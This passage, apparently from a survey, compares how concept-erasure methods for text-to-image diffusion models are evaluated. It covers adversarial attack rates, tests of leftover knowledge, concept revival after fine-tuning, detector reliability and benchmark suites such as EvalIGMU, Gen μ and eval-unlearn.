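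AdvUnlearn's 3.40% ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk is hard to reconcile with the 21.13% in its own paper. *UnHype* and *BARRIER* report identical rows for AdvUnlearn and the base model, including the FID, so the two papers probably copied one earlier measurement. *UnHype* describes a test on 95 prompts and attributes it to the UnlearnDiffAtk paper, which used 142. The 3.40% also can't be a share of 95 images, since three successful attacks would give 3.16% and four would give 4.21%. A reader should compare ASRs only within one table, and only after checking that the team ran every method itself.

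Much of AdvUnlearn's low ASR comes from editing the text encoder, whereas most older methods edit the U-Net. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied AdvUnlearn to the U-Net, its ASR on nudity was 64.79%, only about eight points below ESD's. When they applied ESD to the text encoder without adversarial training, the ASR fell to 3.52%, though the FID rose to 59.10. *TEA*, which presents another text-encoder method, also finds that such methods withstand attacks better. It reports that AdvUnlearn removes explicit content about as well as TEA does under MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D.

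However, editing only the text encoder can't remove the concept for an attacker who controls the vectors, because the unchanged U-Net still responds to the vectors that the original encoder would have produced. *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) points out that a vector that recovers the concept must therefore exist, yet its own attacks didn't always succeed more often on AdvUnlearn than on methods that edit the U-Net. Here, the measured ASR falls short of the known worst case only because the search fails.

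AdvUnlearn's advantage also shrinks when its text encoder moves to another model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues put the encoder they had trained on Stable Diffusion v1.4 into three other models. UnlearnDiffAtk's ASR on nudity was 16.20% for Stable Diffusion v1.5, but 42.96% for Protogen and 61.27% for DreamShaper, two community versions of it. The last two rates are still well below the 83.10% and 90.14% measured with those models' original encoders.

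How much protection AdvUnlearn provides therefore depends on the threat model. Protection is substantial, with a modest loss of image quality, when a company runs the model on its own servers and accepts only text. It is much weaker if the company publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can supply their own vectors or put the public CLIP encoder back.

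## Testing whether the erased concept is still in the model

A model with a low attack success rate may still contain the target concept. AdvUnlearn's U-Net, for example, can still draw it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) therefore looks for what is left of the concept inside the model. Its suite tests seven methods on ten objects and three painters, using Stable Diffusion v1.4 and more than 100,000 generated images. Members of the team helped create three of the tested methods, ESD, UCE and Task Vector.

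### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues describe two ways a concept can disappear from a model's images. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the prompt, so the model generates something else but could still generate the target. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the model unlikely to generate the target whatever the prompt.

Bayes' rule shows where each kind of edit acts. For an image x and a prompt c,

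p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)

Let p(x) be the probability that the model draws x without a prompt, and let p(c | x) measure how well x fits the prompt c. Avoidance changes p(c | x) and leaves p(x) roughly alone, whereas removal lowers p(x) for pictures of the target. In the formula for classifier-free guidance, avoidance mostly changes the bracketed term, ε(z, c) − ε(z), and removal changes ε(z), the prediction without a prompt. An outsider can guide the model with something other than the prompt, such as part of a picture. That can undo avoidance, but it should have much less effect on a model that assigns low probability to pictures of the target.

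UCE and ESD-x edit only the layers through which the prompt enters, so they are more likely to make the model avoid the concept than to remove it. Gradient ascent (GA) should come closer to removal because it reverses the ordinary training objective on 500 pictures of the target, making the model worse at producing them. Task Vector trains a copy of the model on such pictures, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model's weights.

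### Going around the prompt

The suite includes two attacks on the text input. One is UnlearnDiffAtk, and the other is textual inversion, the technique behind CCE. The remaining tests keep the original prompt and change something else:

- Inpainting: the evaluator covers the centre of a picture of the target, and the unlearned model fills the gap.
- Diffusion completion: the base model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and the unlearned model finishes the picture.
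- Added noise: the evaluator adds extra random noise at every step, which lets the model reach images it would otherwise miss. Each prompt gets 24 tries, and CLIP picks the image closest to the target.
- Classifier guidance: a small classifier estimates at each step whether the unfinished latent contains the target, and the evaluator uses it to push the latent in that direction.

The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognises the target, so lower is better. The last column gives accuracy on concepts that were not erased, so higher is better there.

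| Method | Plain prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
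| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |

With the plain prompt, all seven methods appear to erase the concept almost completely. RECE also does well under UnlearnDiffAtk, at 7.2% compared with 10.3% for Task Vector. But when the base model runs the first five denoising steps, the target appears in 36.5% of RECE's images and 2.4% of Task Vector's. RECE also does better than ESD-u under UnlearnDiffAtk but worse under textual inversion. Text vectors that RECE's own search missed can probably still produce the erased concept.

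STEREO's erasure looks complete when the base model runs five steps, but much less so when it runs ten, as the rate rises from 3.2% to 21.2%. Part of that rise may come from the base model, which determines more of the composition in ten steps. The right control would be a model that never learned the concept, like the retain-only model that Cho and colleagues trained on UnlearnCanvas. Without one, it is hard to tell how much the unlearned model contributed to the image.

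GA resists every test in the table but scores only 52.2% on other concepts, compared with 75.0% for UCE. General damage to the model can't explain all of this resistance, because the model still draws other concepts about half the time but almost never draws the target. Still, the two methods that best resist these tests, GA and STEREO, also do the most damage to other concepts.

Classifier accuracy on inpainted images separates the methods poorly. The classifier recognised the target in 61.7% of GA's images and 69.1% of UCE's, against 77.7% for the base model. The inpainted square covers only about a fifth of the image, so the classifier could often recognise the object from the rest. CLIP scores for the square alone are more useful. They were 29.5 for the base model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector, 24.8 for GA and 22.7 for STEREO. Task Vector withstands textual inversion but still fills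 the square with recognisable images, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign of remaining knowledge.

The added-noise result also needs correcting for the choice of sampler. Stable Diffusion can use a deterministic sampler, which adds no new noise after the start, or a random one. Lu and colleagues report that the deterministic sampler almost never produces the target after unlearning. With ordinary random samplers, the target appears in 17% to 18% of UCE's images and 20% to 21% of ESD-x's. The extra noise then adds about four points for UCE and ten for ESD-x, even though the evaluator keeps the best of 24 tries. A suite therefore has to fix the sampler too, because a removal score from a deterministic sampler may not hold for users who choose a random one.

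Papernotes' third-party summary of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* reports that with classifier guidance, the target returned in 45.6% of UCE's images, 30.2% of Task Vector's and 5.8% of STEREO's. Adding noise as well raised these rates to 75.6%, 35.1% and 20.3%. GA's rate stayed at about 4% with or without the added noise, so the classifier, though it was trained on pictures of the target, can't supply the concept to just any model.

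### Tracing a concept while it disappears

Lu and colleagues also prompt the model with the concept's name at successive strengths of erasure and compare the images. Under GA and Task Vector, the concept gradually degrades and shifts towards a neighbouring one. Under ESD-x and ESD-u, the images change abruptly to varied ones that resemble what the model generates with no prompt. The styleless images that ESD produces for Van Gogh prompts on UnlearnCanvas fit this pattern.

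This tracing helps explain the other scores, but it does not provide a pass mark because it relies largely on how the images look. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of erasure overlap in practice. Task Vector, STEREO and MACE appear to remove the concept under some tests and to avoid it under others.

### Searching the starting noise

Other groups have looked for the concept in the latent where generation starts. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) reports that, for every image of an erased concept, many starting latents make the unlearned model produce that concept. *M-ErasureBench* (2026) tests unlearned models in a similar way and finds that nearly all its categories reappear in more than half of images when the evaluator has the weights, even with an empty prompt.

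These results are only limited evidence of remaining knowledge, because a latent can carry a great deal of information about a particular picture, and the right one may supply most of what appears in the output. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* partly answers this objection by showing that the latents it found are about as probable as those for pictures of other things, so pictures of the target are evidently not unusual under the unlearned model. The paper concludes that erasing a concept completely may be intractable.

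### Unlearning that trains on the audit

*Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sen Sharma, Sarkar et al., 2024) introduced an audit similar to diffusion completion. It gives the unlearned model a partly noised latent that carries information about the target and measures how well the model restores the concept. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li et al., October 2026) applied this audit to methods designed to resist adversarial prompts and found that the concept was still recoverable, more so when a method had erased several concepts.

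Deng and colleagues attribute the erased concept's survival to where these methods act. Many edit the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which hold only 2.23% of the U-Net's parameters in Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 13.27% in SDXL. The rest of the network keeps whatever it learned about the target's appearance.

Deng and colleagues' own method, AVCE, also edits the self-attention layers, which receive no text and pass visual information between parts of the image. They report that AVCE cuts attack success rates by a factor of 4.92 and improves audit scores by a factor of 3.84 compared with the strongest earlier method, in tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5, SDXL and Flux 1.0. The audit score is not fully independent, because AVCE uses signals from the audit during training. The same concern applied to AdvUnlearn and UnlearnDiffAtk, and AdvUnlearn's resistance did not extend to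 CCE. Classifier guidance or further training would test AVCE harder.

### Further training brings concepts back

On UnlearnCanvas, styles that a method had already removed came back as it removed others. Ordinary training can also bring back erased concepts. In *The Illusion of Unlearning* (CVPR 2025), George, Dasaraju and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 on ten other concepts in turn. When the erased concept was "golf ball", the ten included golf clubs, tennis balls, yoga mats and piano keyboards. They generated 50 training images for each with a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3, and used negative prompts and a classifier to keep golf balls out, so the unlearned model could not simply relearn the target from them.

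A concept counts as revived when the CLIP score comes within 0.02 of the original model's and a classifier finds the concept in at least 30% of images. The revival point is the number of training concepts it takes to meet both conditions. The table shows part of the results, with the classifier's detections in percent.

| Erased concept | Method | Before further training | After ten concepts | Revival point |
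|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | ESD-u | 0 | 54 | 4 |
| Golf ball | SalUn | 0 | 46 | 3 |
| Golf ball | MACE | 0 | 15 | none |
| Golf ball | UCE | 1 | 11 | none |
| Golf ball | Receler | 0 | 4 | none |
| Van Gogh | ESD-u | 8 | 44 | 5 |
| Van Gogh | SalUn | 15 | 70 | 1 |
| Van Gogh | EDiff | 13 | 60 | 1 |
| Van Gogh | Receler | 0 | 13 | none |
| Nudity | ESD | 24 | 73 | 2 |
| Nudity | MACE | 16 | 70 | none |
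| Nudity | Receler | 0 | 61 | none |

The abstract of *The Illusion of Unlearning* states that unlearned concepts revive and mentions no exceptions. The results in its supplement are more mixed. Of 47 combinations of method and concept, the concept revived in 18 and never met both conditions for revival in 19. In the other ten, the method had not removed the concept to begin with.

Those 19 cases are not all safe either, since in ten of them the classifier found the concept in more than 30% of images at the end. The supplement records no revival for MACE on nudity because the CLIP score stayed near 0.23, even though the classifier's rate rose from 16% to 70%. A low CLIP score may mean that the images match their prompts badly, but they can still contain nudity. For Angelina Jolie, the classifier's starting rate was already 34% with three of the methods, so the 30% threshold means little there.

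The order of the training concepts also matters, but the supplement describes it inconsistently, once as rising similarity to the target, which would put piano keyboards near the start, and once as rising distance, which would put golf clubs there. If the closest concepts came first, the model had probably trained on several sets of golfing scenes before golf balls returned, so the result is weak evidence about unrelated data. George and colleagues also fine-tuned fresh copies of the unlearned model on one concept at a time, which is a better test of their claim that unrelated training is enough to bring a concept back. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues support this claim with their finding that fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated images can restore concepts.

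In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) reused the design, starting with the closest concepts. Golf balls returned after 50 images with ESD-u and at the fourth stage with ESD-x. Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth stage with ESD-u and never with ESD-x. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning changes the same weights as ESD-u and so reverses its edit more easily. Neither concept returned with Receler, which had also resisted recovery in George and colleagues' tests.

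The two studies disagree about which concept UCE failed to remove. Before further training, George and colleagues found golf balls in 1% of UCE's images and Van Gogh's style in 31%. Aladawi and colleagues found golf balls in 80% and Van Gogh's style in 11%, and they suspect that the settings or the format of the text vectors explain the difference. An evaluator therefore has to confirm that the removal worked before measuring whether it lasts.

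Aladawi and colleagues also propose a repair called Projected Gradient Unlearning (PGU), which gives an unlearned model 100 more training steps under restrictions meant to block the concept's return. It takes about six minutes. After PGU, Van Gogh's style peaked at 28.6% of images during fine-tuning of the ESD-u model, down from 71.4%. That is just under the 30% threshold, though the paper calls it complete protection. Golf balls still returned, at the fourth stage instead of the first for ESD-u and with no delay for ESD-x. These results come from the best of several settings, which the researchers compared on the test itself. PGU's restrictions apply only to its own steps, not to later training, so they don't support the paper's claim that PGU guarantees later fine-tuning can't undo the removal.

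*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested ESD, UCE, MACE, FMN, AGE and ConceptPrune and found that small, deliberate changes to the weights often restore the erased concept while hardly affecting the model's other abilities. Erasure with UCE and MACE is therefore not permanent either, although both methods often held up in the tests by George and colleagues.

### Revealing what the publisher removed

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone with both the edited weights and the public base model can also work out which concepts the publisher erased and how many. Its system, TRACER, does this in seconds without generating images. It needs no information about the unlearning method and works on text-to-image and text-to-video models. On image models, it was more accurate than the alternatives tested and ran 150 to 137,000 times faster.

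The finding matters most for privacy. If a publisher removes a handful of people at their request, an outsider can tell who asked from the edited model, but not from the base model, which can still draw them. TRACER assumes that the erased names are in the vocabulary it searches, so the risk is greater for people whose names an outsider would think to include.

AVCE doesn't solve this problem, because it resists audits of whether the concept remains, while TRACER identifies which concept the publisher tried to remove. AVCE also edits the weights, so comparing them with the base model's would still show changes. A method could in principle pass every test for remaining knowledge and still reveal which concepts it targeted.

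### Closed services and published weights

A company that serves images through a closed interface can argue that most of this doesn't apply to it. Its users can't run the base model's first steps, add noise, fine-tune the weights or compare the edited weights with others. The company only needs to suppress outputs, so avoidance is enough if it survives ordinary and adversarial prompts. For this company, UCE's 71.2% under textual inversion is irrelevant, but its 75.0% on other concepts is an advantage over GA.

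That is a good reply for a text-only service whose model never changes. But if a service offers inpainting, where users upload a picture and the model fills in part of it, any user can supply visual context. Suriyakumar and colleagues also point out that developers often combine unlearning with further fine-tuning, so a company can accidentally bring back a concept when it updates its model, and would need to repeat its removal tests after each update. A closed interface also doesn't hide everything. Cho and colleagues argue that the odd images an unlearned model makes for an erased artist could reveal who that artist was.

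A publisher of weights has no such control, so all of the tests apply. How much they matter depends on what else is public. The base models in these studies are public, so anyone who wants the erased content can download the original instead of recovering it from the unlearned version. Deep removal protects against that person only if the publisher unlearns the concept before the first release and never distributes the earlier weights.

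Instability matters even when the base model is public, because it affects people who don't want the content. A developer might choose a model with nudity erased for a children's drawing app, then fine-tune it on harmless illustrations. In tests by George and colleagues, ESD's nudity rate rose from 24% to 73% after training of this general kind. The developer would have no reason to suspect a change without retesting the model.

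## Shared code and leaderboards: EvalIGMU, Gen μ and eval-unlearn

Most of the suites so far come with code, but in practice teams share prompts or pictures, and each team writes or adapts its own program to run the test. Small choices in that program, such as NudeNet's detection threshold or the sampler, can change the scores.

With a shared program, such choices need to be made only once. The program loads the base model, calls every unlearning method in the same way, passes the images to the same judges and records the settings. If it has a fixed interface for new methods, later teams can add their own and compare them with earlier ones under the same conditions. EvalIGMU, the Gen μ challenge and the eval-unlearn library each provide part of this.

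### EvalIGMU and the reliability of detectors

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, introduced EvalIGMU, which covers four concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. Before comparing methods, they tested the detectors that earlier papers had relied on. For this they built DataIGM, a collection with equal numbers of images with and without each concept, from three sources: the datasets behind the detectors (such as WikiArt for styles), Stable Diffusion's training data, and images that Stable Diffusion had generated.

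The table gives percentages for the generated images. Recall is the share of images containing the concept in which the detector finds it. MultClf is the replacement that Liu and colleagues trained.

| Concept | Usual detector | Its recall | Its accuracy | MultClf's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | NudeNet | 56.9 | 78.3 | 99.2 |
| Nudity | Q16 | 5.8 | 52.5 | 99.2 |
| Church | ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 87.9 | 99.1 |
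| Parachute | ResNet-50 | 70.2 | 85.1 | 97.8 |

Detections by NudeNet and ResNet-50 were almost always correct, but both missed many images that contained the target concept. The usual classifier for artists' styles also missed many images from outside WikiArt. Missed detections make unlearning look more effective than it is. Dividing by the base model's detection rate, as Six-CD does, corrects for this only if the detector misses the same share of images before and after unlearning, which is doubtful when unlearning distorts the images.

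Q16's result is especially concerning for HUB, which uses Q16 alone to judge nudity, violence and disturbing images together. HUB's unsafe-content scores may therefore be a poor measure of nudity.

In DataIGM, NudeNet raised a false alarm on fewer than one harmless picture in 100, which seems to contradict the finding in both *TEA* and *VisualErase* that it flags too much. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of harmless pictures used. DataIGM's generated ones come from prompts with the nudity removed, whereas *TEA*'s false alarms came from prompts written to provoke nudity, which often yield scantily clothed people.

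Liu and colleagues also tested two metrics that need no concept-specific training. CLIP scores for images with and without the target overlapped heavily for both nudity and Van Gogh. CLIP accuracy, which checks whether an image is closer to a text describing the target or to an "anchor" text, worked well for objects. On generated images it was right 99.5% of the time for "church" against "bird", but only 77.9% of the time for "nude" against "properly dressed".

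MultClf uses CLIP's image encoder unchanged and adds four small classifiers, one per concept, which Liu and colleagues trained on DataIGM. Its accuracy was between 92.9% and 100% on new images from the same three sources as the training images. The generated images in both sets came from the model before unlearning, so these figures may overstate MultClf's accuracy on unlearned models, whose images often look quite different. Liu and colleagues attribute the older detectors' failures to this kind of mismatch.

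### Five aspects and ten methods

EvalIGMU scores forgetting, preservation, image quality, robustness and efficiency. MultClf measures forgetting. Later papers report its result as the forgetting success rate (FSR), the share of images in which the classifier no longer finds the target. Liu and colleagues use UnlearnDiffAtk to measure robustness.

Preservation concerns the rest of the prompt, as in Six-CD's in-prompt score. Take the prompt "a naked girl playing on a beach". The unlearned model should still draw a girl playing on a beach, so the evaluator compares its images b with the base model's images a for the harmless text p, "a girl playing on a beach":

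CSDR = average over all pairs (i, j) of |CS(aᵢ, p) − CS(bⱼ, p)| ÷ CS(aᵢ, p) × 100

CS is the CLIP score. A lower CSDR (CLIP Score Difference Rate) is better, but it can't reach zero in practice, because two pictures of the same scene from the same model get slightly different CLIP scores and the absolute value stops the differences from cancelling out. LPIPS, the second preservation measure, has the same problem, because it compares how two pictures look and a new seed changes the composition even without unlearning. Liu and colleagues conclude that all ten methods preserve content poorly, but scoring the base model against itself would show how much of the measured difference is damage from unlearning.

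The methods tested were ESD, FMN, SPM, AdvUnlearn, MACE, RECE, Receler, UCE, DoCo, which trains the cross-attention layers adversarially, and ConceptPrune, which removes individual neurons linked to the target. AdvUnlearn had the best and most consistent forgetting results. FMN and SPM removed almost nothing, least of all churches. They were the only methods with passable preservation scores, which they got for churches and parachutes. After nudity removal, up to 38.58% of Receler's images contained no person.

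The image quality results are harder to trust. For churches and parachutes, FID compares the unlearned model with the base model on prompts for other objects, so a method that changes nothing scores very well. For nudity and Van Gogh, it compares the unlearned model's images for the full prompt with the base model's images for the prompt without the target. A model that still generates Van Gogh-style images is far from that reference and gets a bad FID, however good the images are. This would explain why SPM did well on churches but poorly on Van Gogh, and FMN did well on churches but poorly on nudity.

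Liu and colleagues also conclude that methods struggle most with styles, and they say that *Six-CD* found the same. But *Six-CD* names harm and nudity as the hard categories and puts styles among the easier, specific ones. Liu and colleagues' own forgetting scores were worst for churches.

EvalIGMU standardises the scoring more than the methods themselves. Liu and colleagues took some of the unlearned models from AdvUnlearn's code repository and others from official releases, and trained the rest. The running times they report also differ from those in other suites. They estimate 50 seconds for MACE on an A6000 GPU, whereas HUB recorded 140 minutes on the same type of GPU, including data preparation. EvalIGMU tests only prompts that name the target, a limit Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To add a concept, a user has to collect pictures of it and train another small classifier.

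### Gen μ: one score for a competition

Gen μ was a competition at an ICCV 2025 workshop on unlearning and model editing. According to Genμ Challenge's *About the Challenge*, entrants started with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and a list of concepts to remove, and had to return a model that could no longer draw those concepts but could still draw everything else. For example, a model with "golden retriever" removed still had to draw other breeds of dog. Teams could submit 20 models with one concept removed from each, one model with several concepts removed together, or one model with several removed in sequence.

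The organisers combined five accuracies into the Erasing-Retention-Robustness score (ERR), a harmonic mean:

ERR = 5 ÷ (1/A_fgt + 1/A_ret + 1/A_adj + 1/A_ind + 1/A_adv)

A_fgt, A_ind and A_adv measure removal under direct, indirect and adversarial prompts, respectively. A_ret measures retention of unrelated concepts, and A_adj measures retention of related ones, which this challenge calls adjacent. Higher is better for all five.

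A method that scores 90% on four measures and 30% on the fifth has an ordinary average of 78 but an ERR of 64. Unmodified Stable Diffusion would have an ERR close to zero because it removes nothing, whereas HUB's average rank would place it second. ERR still gives more weight to removal, because three of its five terms measure it. A method with 95% on the three removal terms and 60% on the two retention terms has an ERR of 77, while one with 60% on removal and 95% on retention has an ERR of 70.

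The organisers broke ties by ranking higher the model whose weights had changed less from the original. This favours light edits, which may only suppress the concept without removing it. A tie-breaker based on one of the tests for remaining knowledge would have rewarded more thorough removal.

The rules also made overfitting possible in the first round, because entrants had the prompts used for the leaderboard, ran the evaluation script themselves and uploaded the resulting file to Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. After Kaggle had technical problems, the organisers decided to count only models that teams sent them directly. A committee was to run its own tests on those models, including tests of retention and adjacent concepts.

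The challenge's website lists no winner, only a notice that an announcement is coming. In *Genm*, the paper on the challenge, Thakral, Pathak and colleagues (2025) describe baselines from widely used unlearning algorithms, but the abstract contains no scores and no mention of competition entries. They also call Gen μ the first rigorous foundation for systematic evaluation in this field, although UnlearnCanvas had appeared a year earlier. The challenge's main influence so far has been the ERR score, which eval-unlearn has adopted.

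### eval-unlearn: a common interface

Mansi and colleagues at Imperial College London released eval-unlearn, a free Python library, in September 2026. They argue that UnlearnCanvas and HUB are fixed packages of data and scripts, which researchers can extend only by changing the core code. Their library separates the methods and metrics from the program that runs them.

A small wrapper gives each unlearning method one standard function that takes prompts and returns images. Each metric has a function that processes a batch of images and another that calculates the final score. The program takes prompts from the metric's dataset, generates images with the method and passes them to the metric until the prompts run out. It then writes a short report with the scores and a longer one with every setting. Installing a new method or metric registers it automatically, so nobody has to edit the core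 code.

Version 1.1.2 includes twelve methods. ESD, CA, AdvUnlearn, CoGFD and SSD change the weights by training or similar adjustment. CoGFD targets combinations of concepts, and SSD dampens selected weights. UCE and MACE edit the weights mostly by calculation. The other five, SLD, SAFREE, TraSCE, ConceptSteerers and SAeUron, act at generation time. The last two use sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into many separate features. HUB has only one generation-time method.

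| Purpose | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Removal | Attack success rate on I2P |
| Resistance to attacks | Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, P4D |
| Image quality and match to the prompt | FID, CLIP score, TIFA |
| Retention | ERR, UA-IRA |

TIFA checks an image using questions about its content. None of the nine metrics tests whether the model still represents the concept internally or whether further training brings the concept back.

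Mansi and colleagues also run a public leaderboard on Hugging Face that compares all twelve methods on nudity. They write that it reveals "significant accuracy-quality trade-offs", but their paper includes none of the scores, so readers can't tell from the paper alone which methods gain or lose. Because the leaderboard can change as methods and settings do, anyone who cites a position on it should give the date, the library version and the settings, all of which the longer report makes easy to save.

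### What each user can still vary

Logging the settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the library's defaults come from accepted conventions or from each method's original paper, and the original teams chose those values for different tests. For example, ESD's strength setting affects both how much it removes and how much it damages other content. Running each method at several strengths would show whether one method is better than another or just more aggressive by default.

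The methods also differ in base model. Eleven start from Stable Diffusion v1.4, but SLD runs on its own variant, which has had safety fine-tuning. If that variant already produces less nudity than v1.4, SLD gets credit for the difference. Scoring the variant with SLD's steering switched off would correct for this.

Some of the tests also depend on the user. UA-IRA measures retention on prompts that users supply, so two people can report the metric for the same method using different prompts, and their scores may not be comparable. The library generates adversarial prompts on first use and saves them only if the user chooses to, and a new search may find stronger or weaker ones. Publishing a fixed set of attack prompts would remove this variation, but developers could then train against those prompts.

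The largest gap may be that the leaderboard covers only nudity. The library accepts any concept, but a ranking on nudity is little evidence of how well methods remove styles, characters or objects. Mansi and colleagues plan to add more concepts, newer versions of Stable Diffusion and measures of speed and memory.

### A new method and its choice of tests

A shared tool standardises only the parts of an evaluation that researchers use it for. *Concept Acupuncturist*, a method paper from October 2026, shows how much choice they still have. Its method, ConceptACP, uses a sparse autoencoder to find a concept's features, then retrains one cross-attention block to suppress them. Renyang Liu, the first author of the EvalIGMU paper, also co-wrote this one.

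The team reused EvalIGMU's four concepts, prompts and classifiers. They left out its preservation measures and added CLIP accuracy for all four concepts, although Liu and colleagues had found it unreliable for nudity and style. They chose ESD, UCE, ConceptPrune and SAeUron as baselines, but not AdvUnlearn, which had the best forgetting scores in EvalIGMU's comparison.

The main experiments used SDXL-Turbo, a fast model that needs one to four steps per image, which required adapting every baseline. The paper also reports results on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table gives the FSR, averaged over the four concepts, in percent.

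| Method | v1.4 | FID on v1.4 | SDXL-Turbo, one step | SDXL-Turbo, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73.3 | 87.0 | 17.2 | 28.2 |
| UCE | 66.2 | 65.1 | 41.5 | 31.7 |
| ConceptPrune | 51.3 | 81.1 | 38.8 | 45.0 |
| SAeUron | 97.4 | 266.8 | 43.7 | 22.9 |
| ConceptACP | 95.4 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 69.1 |

The 36.34-point gain over the best baseline highlighted in the abstract is the one-step result on SDXL-Turbo. On v1.4, ConceptACP is two points behind SAeUron, though SAeUron's FID is more than three times as high. Testing on a newer model is useful, but this one-step model puts methods designed for about 50 steps at a disadvantage. The team also tuned ConceptACP's two main settings separately for each concept, but followed the official code for the baselines.

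EvalIGMU's classifiers had trouble with the new model, SDXL-Turbo. They found Van Gogh's style in only 42% of the untouched model's one-step images, so its FSR was 57.68% before any unlearning. Relative to that baseline, UCE's FSR of 90% means it removed about 76% of what the classifier had found, while ESD's 58.96% means it removed about 3%. In the four-step test, ESD scored 82.8% on parachutes, far above its other scores, but the team found on inspection that its images had become dense, abstract and cartoonish.

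The robustness test was easier to pass than the standard version of UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for prompts against the model under test. The team instead reused prompts from a search on Stable Diffusion v1.5. For Van Gogh, those prompts worked on SDXL-Turbo only 14.14% of the time before unlearning, so a low success rate afterward is weak evidence of protection.

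## How method rankings change between suites

Scores on one suite don't show whether the winning method would also win on another, because the suites measure unlearning differently. For a painter's style, UnlearnCanvas counts how often a classifier assigns the image to another style, Six-CD measures how well the image matches the style's name, and HUB uses a vision-language model to look for the style. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) explain in *I-CARE* that scores from separate benchmarks are comparable only if the benchmarks share a template, and they propose one for studying damage to related concepts.

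Ranks are easier to compare between suites, because each team used one set of prompts and judges for all its methods. This works only for methods that several suites tested, which excludes SalUn. SalUn had the best balance of scores on UnlearnCanvas, but Six-CD, HUB, EraseBench, SEE and eval-unlearn don't include it.

### Styles and objects on UnlearnCanvas and Six-CD

Only ESD, UCE, FMN and SPM appear in both suites. Higher is better in the UnlearnCanvas columns, and lower is better in the Six-CD columns.

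| Method | UnlearnCanvas, styles removed (%) | Six-CD, CLIP score for the style | UnlearnCanvas, objects removed (%) | Six-CD, objects still detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 0.224 | 92.2 | 8.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 0.249 | 94.3 | 9.8 |
| FMN | 88.5 | 0.283 | 45.6 | 70.3 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 0.306 | 71.3 | 50.3 |

The four methods rank in the same order on styles in UnlearnCanvas and Six-CD, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time (1 in 24). On objects, UCE leads on UnlearnCanvas and ESD leads on Six-CD, but the Six-CD gap is only 1.7 points. The two methods' bootstrap errors on Six-CD are 1.4 and 1.5 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points and is too small to show which method is better on that suite.

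On both suites, FMN is clearly better than SPM on styles and clearly worse on objects. The two suites use different targets, judges and base models, so this reversal is probably a property of the methods.

However, both suites name the style or object in the prompt, which may explain some of their agreement. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five methods on 206 concepts, using descriptions as well as names. One description of "dog" is "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". Most methods removed concepts noticeably less well when the prompt only described them. A ranking based on names may therefore not hold for users who describe what they want.

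### Ranks in five suites

The next table adds HUB, EraseBench, SEE and eval-unlearn. It ranks seven methods, with 1 as the best, and each suite's ranks are among whichever of the seven it tested. A dash means that the suite did not test the method. A question mark means that eval-unlearn includes the method but Mansi and colleagues print no score for it. CA appears as "AC" in HUB. The EraseBench rows use its harmonic mean, which combines removal with retention.

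| Test | ESD | UCE | MACE | SLD | CA | FMN | SPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles, UnlearnCanvas | 1 | 2 | – | – | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Styles, Six-CD | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | – | 5 | 6 |
| Styles, HUB | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| Styles, EraseBench | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| Objects, UnlearnCanvas | 2 | 1 | – | – | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Objects, Six-CD | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | – | 6 | 5 |
| Objects, EraseBench | 2 | 3 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
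| Objects, SEE | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – | 4 |
| Celebrities, Six-CD | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | – | 6 | 5 |
| Celebrities, HUB | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| Characters, Six-CD | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | – | 6 | 5 |
| Characters, HUB | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Harm, Six-CD | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – | 5 | 6 |
| Nudity, Six-CD | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | – | 5 | 6 |
| All unsafe content, HUB | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | – | – |
| Nudity, eval-unlearn | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | – | – |
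| Retention, UnlearnCanvas | 3 | 5 | – | – | 1 | 4 | 2 |
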